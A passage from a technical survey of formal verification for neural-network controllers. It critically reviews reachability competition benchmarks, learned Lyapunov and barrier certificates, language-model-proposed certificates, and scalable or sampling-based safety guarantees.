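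VerticalCAS has the opposite problem, because no network could pass some of its scenarios. Its networks advise a pilot descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet. The strongest response the advice allows is an upward acceleration of g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even with that response, a plane that starts out descending at 25.5 feet per second loses 29.5 feet in the first two seconds, and from the nearest starting altitude it has only 29 feet to lose. A plane that starts at 28.5 feet per second loses even more. Those two speeds account for four of the five falsified scenarios.

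The fifth depends on how the pilot chooses among the allowed accelerations. At 22.5 feet per second, the networks pass if the pilot always picks the middle one and fail if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The written specification requires safety under every possible choice, but each scenario fixes one rule for choosing. The aircraft also start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and the test stops after ten, so even a "verified" verdict doesn't cover the moment when they pass. Nor does a "falsified" verdict mean that they nearly collided.

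The airplane's pitch angle can start at 1 radian, which is also the maximum allowed. In 2022, JuliaReach's developers found that this produced a violation immediately, and they ignored that violation to get a less trivial one.

The names of the two double-pendulum controllers are also misleading. The tools falsified the "more robust" controller, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the "less robust" one, but the two have different specifications. The "more robust" controller has to keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.5 and 1.5, and the "less robust" one only between −1.7 and 2. Both start with values as high as 1.3. The counterexample for the "more robust" controller starts with all four variables at 1.3 and crosses the limit within 18 control steps, or 0.36 seconds. Nobody has published a verdict for the two controllers on the same specification, so the results don't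 show which one is safer.

The navigation benchmark compares two networks with the same architecture and the same specification, which requires a robot to get past an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained one network by ordinary RL and the other by a set-based method, which updates the weights on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds but needed 412 seconds for the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the set-trained network and 640 for the ordinary one, which JuliaReach couldn't verify. Both networks satisfy the specification, so the results differ only because one network is harder to verify. At this size, the training method matters more for verification than another year of work on the tools.

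### Why docking is still open

In the Docking benchmark, a spacecraft moves near another one, and for 40 seconds its speed, in metres per second, must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 times the distance between them in metres. The benchmark has only four state variables and linear plant dynamics, yet no tool has solved it since it was added to the competition in 2022.

Sasaki and colleagues blame this formula, the only nonlinear specification in the competition, but it can't be the whole explanation. CORA's developers report that the reachable set itself "explodes over time", which would be a problem under any specification. And JuliaReach proved the nonlinear formula once its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

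The full starting set also leaves almost no margin. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396. An enclosure 2 percent too wide breaks the limit there. On the halved range, the highest starting speed is 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance. With its thrusters off, a spacecraft starting in the halved range would stay below about 0.22 for the whole 40 seconds, while the limit would be at least 0.38. Coasting from the full range can break the limit, so the unproved part of the problem is where the network has to brake.

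JuliaReach has nevertheless improved greatly on this task. It could prove the specification for about four millionths of the starting set's volume in 2022 and 2023, and for a quarter of it in 2026, but the official verdict was "unknown" in all three years.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

All ten benchmarks from 2022 are still in use, and that year's tools had already verified or falsified all of them except docking. Two results, for the single pendulum and the "less robust" double pendulum, have since changed from "falsified" to "verified", both after the organisers changed the specification in 2024. Before that change, the double pendulum's variables had to stay between −1 and 1.7.

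The competition's success rates rose from 60 percent in 2021 to 75 percent in 2022 and 78.3 percent in 2023. These rates count falsified instances as successes, which is appropriate for testing software but makes them easy to misread as the share of controllers found to be safe. In 2023, for example, CORA decided 19 of 20 instances, and nine of those verdicts were "falsified".

The organisers added navigation and CartPole in 2024. CROWN-Reach verified both navigation controllers that year, and CORA verified the harder one in 2025. Together, the sound tools decided the same 21 instances in 2024 and 2026, so progress since 2024 has been in speed and in how many tools can solve each task. JuliaReach's time on the first TORA instance fell from 25 minutes in 2023 to 3 minutes in 2024 and 66 seconds in 2026, with the starting set split into 240 boxes each time. The first drop coincided with a much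 looser error tolerance and simpler polynomials, so its developers seem to have found that the proof required less precision than they had been using. The latest speed-up followed a rewrite of the code for Taylor models.

Sasaki and colleagues argue for keeping the 12 benchmarks because several remain open and a stable set lets researchers compare one year with the next. They also call for harder ones, with larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more demanding specifications. In 2022 and again in 2023, the organisers planned to add plants that switch between different equations of motion, as a walking robot does when its foot touches the ground, but neither of the two benchmarks added since then is of that kind. The limits of a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 state variables are the same as in 2022.

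## Learned certificates and the systems they are proved on

Unlike the competition's reachability proofs, a certificate isn't limited to a fixed end time. But researchers still have to check its conditions at every state in a region, and they choose the plant, the region and often what counts as success.

### The Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Write the closed loop as x′ = f(x), with the controller already inside f, and call the goal state x*. The system must stay at the goal once it is there, so f(x*) = 0. A function V is then a Lyapunov function on a region if

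- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state in the region except x*.

∇V lists the slopes of V along each state variable, so V′ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If the system advances in discrete steps, from x to g(x), the second condition becomes V(g(x)) < V(x). Dawson and colleagues also give a weaker version, which requires only that V′ be at most zero. Under this condition, a system that starts close to the goal stays close but may never reach it.

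The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole region where the conditions hold. Take a mass on a spring with friction, where x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity:

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂

The function V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² works here, since V′ = −(x₁² + x₂²). Suppose someone has checked this only in the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1. From the corner (1, 1), the mass leaves the box at once even though V is falling, and the check doesn't cover what happens next. The proof covers only the states in a set {V ≤ c} that fits entirely inside the box, because V would have to rise for the system to leave that set. The largest such set has c = 5/6 and fills 59 percent of the box. A proved region of attraction is therefore usually a level set of V, and its size depends on the size of the box.

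For a barrier function B, the conditions are

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B′(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross the surface B = 0 from negative to positive B, and the third condition prevents this at all times. (Some papers reverse the signs.) Dawson and colleagues use a stronger third condition, such as B′ ≤ −γB everywhere for some positive γ, which also drives the system back towards the safe set if it starts outside. A barrier function doesn't guarantee that the system makes progress towards its goal, since a drone that hovers in a safe corner forever can satisfy all three conditions.

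### The training loop

Most methods train the controller and the certificate together, in a loop:

1. Propose a controller and a V, and train both on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the conditions fail.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions.
3. Add those states to the training data and retrain, until the search finds no more.
4. Run a verifier on a bounded region.

In step 2, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang et al., 2024) used gradient search, which takes much less computation but can miss violations, so step 4 matters more.

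The loop tends to fail if it starts from a poor controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, therefore put another stage before it. They train V to resemble the function

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral follows the trajectory from x for all time and measures distance from the goal, and a and p are positive constants. W is near 0 if the system gets home quickly and equals 1 if it never does, so the states with W < 1 are exactly the true region of attraction. This gives the training procedure a running estimate of where the boundary lies. It samples states on both sides, and it periodically enlarges the training box to contain the trajectories that converged.

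Li and colleagues tested the stages separately on cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. With the loop alone, no run passed even a simulation test. With the first stage alone, every run passed the simulation test but none passed verification. With both, every run passed verification. The first-stage controllers may well have been stable, since verification can also fail because V is a bad certificate for a good controller. Simulation couldn't show whether the problem was the controller or V.

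Tools such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes, while the region of interest is a level set. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues explains the usual solution, which is to prove that for every x in the box, either V(x) > c or V decreases. Proving V′ < 0 is also difficult near the goal, because V′ approaches zero there and a trained V is never exactly right. The two-stage method therefore leaves out a small set {V ≤ c₁}. It proves that V′ < 0 wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and that no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ can leave through the sides of the box.

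Every trajectory starting in {V ≤ c₂} therefore enters {V ≤ c₁} and stays there, but it is not guaranteed to converge to the goal. In all the systems Li and colleagues checked, the excluded set takes up less than 0.1 percent of the region's volume. This is nearly negligible in two dimensions, but in four dimensions a set with 0.1 percent of the volume can be 18 percent as wide as the region.

The verifier also adjusts c₁ and c₂ as it runs, shrinking the band to exclude any counterexample it finds. The method is sound and saves a lot of time, but it makes the region an output of the proof, so a run can succeed with whatever region remains. In the reachability competition, by contrast, a controller has to meet a specification that someone else wrote. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues (2023) succeeded on cartpole in every run, but its region had a volume of 0.021, compared with 306 for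 the two-stage method.

### The same few plants

Chang and colleagues' test systems included an inverted pendulum and a car tracking a curved path. The car's state consists of its distance from the path and its heading error. Yang and colleagues kept both systems and added a planar quadrotor, a drone that flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) used the same systems. Li and colleagues also used them, along with several from Wu.

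In the path-tracking task, a car on a curve has to keep steering even when it is exactly on the path. Li and colleagues found that the code released with the 2019 paper forces the steering to zero at zero error. The goal is then not an equilibrium, so the car drives off it and the stability guarantee is void. Checking every state would have revealed the mistake, because V is lowest at the goal and must rise as the car leaves. But the 2019 paper is among those that leave out a neighbourhood of the goal, which may be why the mistake was missed. Li and colleagues found the same kind of fault in all the controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released with a 2024 paper. One outputs 0.37 at the goal, where the correct output is 0.

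The table gives results from Li and colleagues, who trained each method five times on each system. Region sizes are average volumes in the units of each system's state variables, so they can be compared only within a row. A dash means there is no result.

| System | State variables | Region, two-stage method | Largest region, earlier methods | Evidence for the two-stage result | Verification time | Successful runs of 5: two-stage, Yang, Shi |
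|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | Proof | 3.9 s | 5, 4, 4 |
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | 302.5 | 130.3 | Proof | 3.0 s | 5, 3, 3 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,946.5 | 487.5 | Proof | 3.6 s | 5, 5, 4 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169.2 | 306.3 | Proof | 3.9 s | 5, 3, 2 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 122.0 | 24.1 | Proof | 3.8 s | 5, 5, 3 |
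| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 73.8 | 14.9 | Proof | 3.7 s | 5, 5, 5 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 306.1 | 0.93 | Proof | 21 hours | 5, –, 1 |
| PVTOL (planar take-off and landing aircraft) | 6 | 19,100 | 49.9 | Search found no violation | – | 5, –, 4 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.64 million | 44.5 | Search found no violation; proof for a thin band | 58 hours for the band | 5, 5, 4 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | – | Search found no violation | – | 5, –, – |

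All the two-dimensional proofs took about four seconds. The SMT solver dReal, used in earlier work, took between two minutes and 11 hours on the same problems and returned no answer for cartpole. Even with the faster verifier, going from two state variables to four raised the time almost 20,000-fold, although cartpole's equations are also more complicated.

No six-dimensional system has a full proof. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier checked only states where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This shows that a drone inside {V ≤ 0.2} never leaves it, but not that it approaches the goal. Li and colleagues had only simulation results for a 12-dimensional quadrotor.

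The success counts are useful because many papers in this field show only the certificates that worked. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Ren, Xue and colleagues, reports failures even more directly. Their method lists the linear regions of the network that the surface B = 0 passes through and checks the barrier condition in each one. They tested 24 learned certificates for four systems with two to six state variables and found that seven were wrong. An earlier method verified five of the 24 and refuted none. In six dimensions, refuting a certificate with just 24 hidden neurons took almost nine hours.

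### Is this a fair yardstick?

There is a good case for testing on these standard systems. Researchers reuse the same equations and often the same motor limits, so a reader can compare results from different years. The systems also aren't trivial. An upright pendulum falls over without control, and a cartpole controller must manage four variables with a single force. Shi's method failed in three of five runs on the pendulum with the weaker motor, so even a two-dimensional task can separate good methods from poor ones.

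One objection to these plants is that researchers picked them partly because their tools could handle them. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about certificate benchmarks in general. They collected 233 test problems from 15 papers and an existing benchmark, then merged duplicates and variants of the same equations and dropped problems outside their scope. This left 80 distinct systems, including seven of the 29 problems with five or more state variables.

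The table above has some of the same redundancy. The equations for the PVTOL aircraft and the planar quadrotor describe the same vehicle, apart from constants such as the mass. One set expresses velocity along the aircraft's own axes and the other along fixed axes, and a rotation converts one to the other. The ducted fan is also an aircraft flying in a vertical plane, so the six-dimensional evidence comes from one kind of machine.

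The motor limits are also generous. The "weak" pendulum motor can exert 1.02 times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, and the strong one 8.15 times, so either can lift the pendulum directly from any angle. A motor weaker than gravity would have to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which is a harder control problem and isn't in the set.

The benchmark tasks seem reasonable for comparing two methods on small, smooth plants with exactly known equations, but a poor basis for estimating how often a method would work on a new machine, because they are not a sample of the machines people want to control.

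### Why a larger region can mislead

Region size has become the main score in these papers, and the reported gains are very large. Li and colleagues summarise theirs as 5 to 150,000 times, although three of the two-dimensional gains in their table are only 2.3 to 3.8 times. Much of the growth with dimension arises because volume multiplies the gains in each direction. In six dimensions, a region 150,000 times larger is about 7.3 times as wide in each direction. The 330-fold gain on cartpole is a factor of 4.3 in width, and the sixfold gain on the strong pendulum is a factor of 2.5. These improvements are real, but they differ much less in width than in volume.

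Plots have a different problem, because they must show a six-dimensional region on two axes. A slice holds the other variables fixed, usually at the goal. A projection includes a point if any values of the other variables would put it in the region. Suppose a region contains the states where position plus velocity is within 0.1 of zero and position is between −1 and 1. Its projection onto position runs from −1 to 1, while its slice at zero velocity runs only from −0.1 to 0.1. Li and colleagues use both terms for their plots of six-dimensional regions. If the plots are slices, every point represents a drone whose other four variables are exactly at their target values.

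The comparison also partly reflects the size of the box that bounds the state. The earlier methods train inside a fixed box, and their regions can't extend beyond it, whereas the two-stage method enlarges its box as it goes. Some of the extra volume also has little practical value. The strong pendulum's region has an area of 2,946 rad²/s. If it covered only one full turn, its range of angular velocities would have to average 469 rad/s, or about 37 revolutions per second in either direction. Otherwise it must include angles more than half a turn from upright, which are the same physical positions counted again.

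The baseline figures come from Li and colleagues' own runs of other people's methods. This is normal practice, and Huan Zhang, one of the authors, also co-wrote the Yang and Shi papers, so the team presumably knew how to run them. Even so, some of the figures look fragile:

- The 330-fold gain on cartpole compares the new method with the one run of Shi's method that succeeded.
- Yang's method gets a region of 71 with the strong pendulum motor and 217 with the weak one. A strong motor can do everything a weak one can, so the best possible region can't be smaller. The result must reflect the training settings.
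- The earlier methods prove stability for discrete steps and the new one for continuous feedback, so the proofs concern different closed loops.
- For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues mark their own success rate as resting on a search for violations, but not those of Yang and Shi. This suggests that the 150,000-fold comparison sets an unproved region against proved ones.

A fairer comparison would specify in advance which starting states matter for the task, then measure what share of them each method can certify.

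### Certificates as competition benchmarks

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks come close to this because they give every tool the same certificate and set of states. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the creators' descriptions of both benchmarks.

The description of cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates, lists nine control tasks with two networks each, one containing a certificate after initial training and the other after further tuning. That would make 18 networks, but the 2026 competition lists 12, so it probably used six of the tasks. Each network has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and contains the certificate, controller, plant and safety constraint. A tool has to prove two inequalities at every state in a box. One means that the states the certificate labels safe satisfy the constraint, and the other means that the system can't leave that set.

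LSNC-ReLU is about Lyapunov stability. The α,β-CROWN team trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V for the planar quadrotor using Shi's method. They then replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that tools that can't handle sines and cosines could take part. Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Solving all of them doesn't prove the quadrotor stable across the whole region, even in the approximate model, unless the rings cover that region.

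A proof for the approximation can carry over to the original equations, but only with extra work. Let g(x) be the true next state and ĝ(x) the network's version. Suppose that they never differ by more than ε, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

V(g(x)) ≤ V(ĝ(x)) + Lε

So V is sure to fall in the original model only where it falls by more than Lε in the approximate one. Close to the goal V hardly falls at all, so the argument fails there for any ε above zero. Ladner and colleagues give no value for ε, so a "verified" result on LSNC-ReLU applies to the ReLU network, not to a quadrotor. The same may be true of parts of cersyve. Some of its tasks have nonlinear dynamics, but its networks contain only linear operations and ReLUs, which can't represent most nonlinear dynamics exactly.

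### Certificates proposed by language models

A language model can propose a certificate without anyone having to trust the model, since a certificate is easier to check than to find. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model must supply a controller as well as a barrier function. Each candidate is quickly tested on 5,000 sampled states, and SMT solvers then try to prove the conditions. When a candidate fails, the model is told which condition failed and tries again.

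With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 41 and 17 from a single prompt. Both models are now old, so these rates don't indicate what current models could do. The procedure also keeps a database of solved problems and shows the model the most similar one, which helps most if the benchmark contains many similar problems.

The number of state variables says little about how hard these problems are. One of the four-dimensional examples is

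x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5,  x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3,  x₃′ = −0.5x₃,  x₄′ = −0.3x₄

The system's x₁ starts around 2 and drifts towards 4.5, while every unsafe state has x₁ of at least 9. The function B = x₁ − 8 is therefore a valid barrier, and the other three variables are irrelevant. Another example gives the controller a separate, unlimited input for each of its four state variables, so it can push each one directly back towards zero, whereas cartpole's controller has one limited force for all four.

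Cao and colleagues made the test harder by adding 25 systems to the 80 distinct ones from the literature. Most of the additions were modified or newly built to have more state variables or limits on the control input, and the number of systems with at least five state variables rose from 7 to 25. Their program, LLM2Cert, also uses a language model to propose candidates and screens them on samples. It then splits the certificate conditions into separate statements, each of which needs either a definite proof from an SMT solver or a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 problems from the literature and 15 of the 25 additions, or 81 of 105 in total. It also solved eight of the ten problems that Taheri's procedure had failed to solve.

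Cao and colleagues require certificates to meet the exact conditions, without excluding a neighbourhood of the goal or replacing sines with polynomials. On the 51 systems that at least one of five existing methods could handle, those methods verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of the 19 held up under the exact conditions. Four others failed the recheck, and for the remaining four dReal gave an inconclusive answer, meaning that it had found a counterexample only to a slightly weakened version of the problem. These eight systems may still be stable and safe, but their certificates hadn't established what a reader would assume.

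LLM2Cert has an advantage over the methods earlier in this section because its certificates and controllers are short formulas. In one of its examples, the barrier function is 1 − x₁² − x₂² and one of the two control inputs is −x₁/(1 + x₁²). A person can check most of that by hand. When an engineer can choose the controller, a formula like this may be the better choice. If the controller is already a trained network, the proof has to include the network, and the success rates of BarrierBench and LLM2Cert don't show how often such a proof would succeed.

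## Guarantees claimed for higher-dimensional systems

The proofs described so far cover up to 12 state variables for one quadrotor over 5 seconds, and up to four when a Lyapunov function is learned together with its controller. Other papers report guarantees for ten variables, for 50 vehicles or for more than a thousand agents. Some of these guarantees are complete proofs, and some are proofs about small parts of a large system. Others are theorems whose conditions nobody has checked for the trained network, or statistical statements about randomly chosen starting states.

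### Complete proofs from better algorithms

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, prove stability for a system with ten state variables. Their Lyapunov function V is a ReLU network, so it is linear within each of the regions into which its ReLUs cut the state space. Their program starts in one region and crosses each wall into the next until it has found them all. It then makes two checks in every region:

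1. V must be positive. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate V at the corners.
2. V′ = ∇V · f(x) must be negative. ∇V is constant within the region, so the closed loop f is the only nonlinear part left. The program handles it with linear bounds and branch and bound.

Other verifiers bound V and f together over the whole state space, which makes the bounds much looser. The table shows the effect on some of the systems. The total time is an average over the successful runs and includes training V and retraining it after each failed check. The last two columns give the time to check a finished, valid V.

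| System | State variables | Neural controller | Regions | Total time | Check, Hyperlyve | Check, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yes | 37 | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s |
| Lorenz system (a simple model of convection) | 3 | No | 10,868 | 43 s | 11.7 s | 32.7 s |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Yes | 3,010 | 3,194 s | 143 s | Over 1 hour |
| Epidemic in 6 communities | 6 | No | 256 | 8.3 s | 3.4 s | 21.8 s |
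| Epidemic in 10 communities | 10 | No | 107 | 77 s | About 3 s | Over 1 hour |

The ten-variable system is an epidemic model with no controller, and it's much easier than its dimension suggests. Each variable is the infected share of one community, and the equations are

x′ = Mx − (a term that is never negative),

where the matrix M describes how a small outbreak grows or shrinks. If small outbreaks die out exponentially, there are positive weights w for which every entry of wᵀM is negative. The weighted sum V = wᵀx then falls from every state except zero. This is a valid Lyapunov function with a single linear region, and the argument works for any number of communities.

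The region counts also suggest that the learned certificates are simple. Yarbrough and colleagues cite an estimate that a ReLU network with random weights, m neurons and p inputs has on the order of mᵖ/p! regions. For the Lorenz certificate, with 48 neurons, the estimate is about 18,000, close to the actual count. For the ten-community certificate, with 24 neurons, the estimate is 17 million, but the certificate has 107 regions.

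That certificate would not be possible for a ten-variable robot. The certificate's first layer has eight neurons, so V stays at zero along a line through the origin. This is harmless in the epidemic model because every state on that line, apart from the origin, would require at least one negative infection level. A robot can usually approach its goal from every side, so V would be zero at states other than the goal.

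The largest proof with a neural controller in the loop is for the robot arm, which has four state variables. The whole run took close to the one-hour limit, but checking the final V took only 143 seconds, so most of the time was spent finding a V that would pass. The two-stage method for cartpole trains the controller to make this easier, which Hyperlyve can't yet do.

There is also a gap in what the proofs cover. Yarbrough and colleagues describe them as showing stability throughout a given box, but none of their checks establishes that trajectories stay in the box. One of their two-variable test systems is

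x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  x₂′ = −x₂,

on the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it falls back. The arm has the same problem, because its joints can start at the edge of the box and moving outwards. As with the mass on a spring, the proof is good only for a level set of V that fits inside. The epidemic model is unaffected, since infected shares can't go below 0 or above 1.

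Verification of neural barrier functions has reached a similar size. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends CROWN-style bounds to a network's gradient. The method covers the state space with triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits any for which the bounds are inconclusive. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the paper's two easiest problems, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds.

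The six systems tested had two to four state variables. Five needed between 1,432 and 25,446 regions. The sixth, presumably the four-variable cartpole, needed 3,026,098 regions and took 36 minutes on an old consumer graphics card.

A control barrier function also makes a weaker claim than a barrier function for a finished controller. It uses the opposite sign, with B ≥ 0 on the safe side, and the condition is that wherever B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted input u gives

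B′(x, u) ≥ −B(x).

This proves that a safe input exists, but not that a particular neural controller chooses it. An engineer would still need a safety filter, a program that overrides the controller when its command breaks the condition. In the cartpole problem, "unsafe" means only that the cart is more than 2 metres from the centre, so the pole can fall over without the state counting as unsafe. Once the pole leans past 30 degrees, the state is outside the region that Vertovec and colleagues checked, and the proof no longer guarantees that the cart can be kept within 2 metres of the centre.

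### Covering a larger region in stages

Splitting a proof into parts can help even when the number of state variables stays the same. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this for a spacecraft docking with another. The problem has four state variables and the same speed limit as the reachability competition's unsolved docking problem.

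They first trained one controller and one certificate for starting positions within 3 metres of the target along each axis. Only two of five runs succeeded, and at 4 metres none did within 12 hours. They then trained a second controller for a larger starting region. It only had to bring the spacecraft into the region that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. Five such stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away.

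Each stage must end inside the region where the next certificate is valid, without breaking the speed limit on the way. A verifier checks this for every state. If every handover from one stage to the next meets this condition, the proofs combine into one proof for the whole journey.

The five-stage certificate took between 5.7 and 9.1 hours. These times count only the fastest of five runs at each earlier stage, so the total computation was greater. Each stage after the first added about 2 metres. The spacecraft in the original task starts 150 metres away, which would take about 75 stages at that rate.

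Mandal and colleagues also made the task easier to verify by cutting the starting distance used in the initial training to 5 metres, reducing the width of the controller's layers from 256 neurons to 20, and changing the reward to discourage spiral paths. The proof shows that the spacecraft eventually docks, but not that it docks quickly. The certificate only has to fall by 10⁻⁷ per step, so a drop of 1 could take ten million steps. In simulation, most of the larger networks they tried docked in 50 to 60 steps.

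### Many small systems joined together

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports guarantees for a line of 50 vehicles with two state variables each, a formation of 20 drones with six each, and a power network of 50 inverters with three each. The three systems therefore have 100, 120 and 150 state variables in total.

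The property they prove is string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Each agent i has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, and at every step it must satisfy

Vᵢ(next) ≤ γᵢᵢVᵢ + Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the agents j that influence it directly, dᵢ is the disturbance and ψ is a constant. The gains γ measure how strongly each agent's present state affects agent i's next one. For every agent, they must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε above zero.

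Let V be the largest of the Vᵢ. Since no Vⱼ exceeds V, the condition gives

V(next) ≤ (1 − ε)V + ψ|d|,

with |d| the largest disturbance. V therefore settles at or below ψ|d|/ε, however many agents there are.

Suppose each vehicle's gains are 0.5 for itself and 0.4 for the vehicle ahead. They add up to 0.9, and a steady error shrinks by a factor of 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 from one vehicle to the next. If the second gain is 0.6, the error can grow by a factor of 1.2 per vehicle, making it 2.5 times as large after five vehicles and about 9,100 times as large after 50. Every vehicle is still stable on its own, so checking them one at a time for ordinary stability wouldn't reveal the problem.

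The verifier only has to examine one agent and its neighbours at a time. If agents have the same equations, controller, certificate and gains, their conditions are identical, and one check covers all of them. Verification time therefore rose only from 41 to 47 seconds between 10 and 50 vehicles, and from 785 to 791 seconds between 6 and 20 drones. When Zhou and colleagues trained and verified every agent separately, they reached the four-hour limit with 50 vehicles, and with as few as six drones.

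A thousand weakly coupled vehicles can be verified as a thousand small problems, or a handful if most of the vehicles are identical, so they are not equivalent to one system with a thousand state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 10⁴ boxes for two vehicles with two state variables each, but 10¹⁰⁰ for a line of 50 such vehicles treated as a single system.

A single machine usually can't be split into subsystems this way. For a drone with position p, velocity v and time step Δ, the next position is p + Δv. If position were its own subsystem with V = |p|, its gain on itself would already be 1, so adding the influence of velocity would keep the gains from summing to less than 1. Position and velocity therefore have to stay in one subsystem. In a quadrotor, velocity also depends on tilt, and tilt on the turning rates, which ties nearly all 12 variables together. The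 method works for a line of vehicles because each vehicle, with its controller, already recovers from its own errors faster than its neighbours can disturb it.

Adding agents to an already verified network also requires assuming that the old agents don't react to the new ones. This is reasonable for cars that respond only to the car in front, but it fails for power networks in which neighbouring inverters affect each other and for drones that dodge one another.

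The equations of motion are also partly unknown in this work, so Zhou and colleagues approximate them with a network and measure its error on a grid of points. To cover the states between grid points, they add a term based on how fast the true and approximate equations can change, and they assume this rate is known for the true equations. The number of grid points again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. One drone and the drone it follows have 12 state variables between them, so even three points per axis make 531,441 points.

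The error also affects what they can prove near the goal. To allow for it, they subtract a positive margin δ from the right-hand side of the condition. When every agent is exactly at its goal and nothing disturbs it, that side equals −δ. Since V can't be negative, the condition as written can't hold there, so any check that succeeds must have left out some states.

String stability limits how far the gaps between vehicles can stray from their intended values, but it doesn't guarantee collision avoidance either unless this limit is shown to be smaller than the intended gap. The property is still valuable. In a test with large, slow speed changes, the original controller amplified the disturbance by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, while the verified controller kept the factor at 0.993.

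### Learned certificates without a verifier

The studies with the most agents do not include verification. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks, a barrier function and a controller, for groups of robots that must reach their goals without colliding. Each robot uses only what it can sense nearby, so the same networks can run on any number of robots. They trained the networks with eight robots and tested them in simulation with more than 1,000.

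They also prove that a single barrier function of this kind can guarantee safety for a group of any size, but only if the function meets the barrier conditions everywhere, which training alone doesn't ensure. The evidence for the trained networks' safety is how often they succeed in simulation.

The success rate is above 95 percent in crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, but Zhang and colleagues say only that it is over 55 percent in complex environments with nonlinear dynamics. Both are large improvements on an earlier version of the method, which succeeded less than about 20 percent of the time in the first setting and less than 10 percent in the second. A robot that stays safe but never reaches its goal also counts as a failure, so not all failures are collisions.

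The paper on the earlier version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), reports safety and success rates separately for one series of tests. With 128 agents and 32 obstacles, the success rate fell to 84 percent, but the safety rate did not drop below 99.12 percent in any of the tests. If the safety rate is the share of agents that avoid a collision, 99.12 percent would still allow about one colliding agent per run in a group of 128, while a valid barrier function would allow none.

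Verifying such a function should be easier than verifying the whole group, since the function depends only on one agent's surroundings. But an agent with four state variables and five neighbours of the same kind still gives a problem with 24 variables, before counting obstacles. The complete proofs for learned control barrier functions described above cover systems with at most four variables.

### Guarantees from sampled starting states

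Sampling can give a real, though statistical, guarantee if researchers choose the samples at random and state in advance what they will conclude. They often use it to correct the output of DeepReach, a method introduced by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin that estimates the safety margin of each state. This margin is the closest the system would come to the unsafe set by time T under the best possible control. A positive margin means the state is safe.

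The exact margin satisfies a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Standard solvers store the solution on a grid, which limits them to about five or six state variables. DeepReach instead trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and times. It needs no grid, but the network makes errors, so a positive estimate m(x) doesn't prove that x is safe. The correction works as follows:

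1. Draw N starting states independently from some distribution P.
2. Simulate each one under the controller that DeepReach provides, and note which ones fail.
3. Let δ be the highest estimate m(x) among the failures, or 0 if there are none above 0. Accept only states with m(x) > δ.

Some accepted states may still fail, because the samples may have missed them. Let q be the probability that a new state drawn from P is accepted and fails. The guarantee is

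Pr(q ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β,  provided that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

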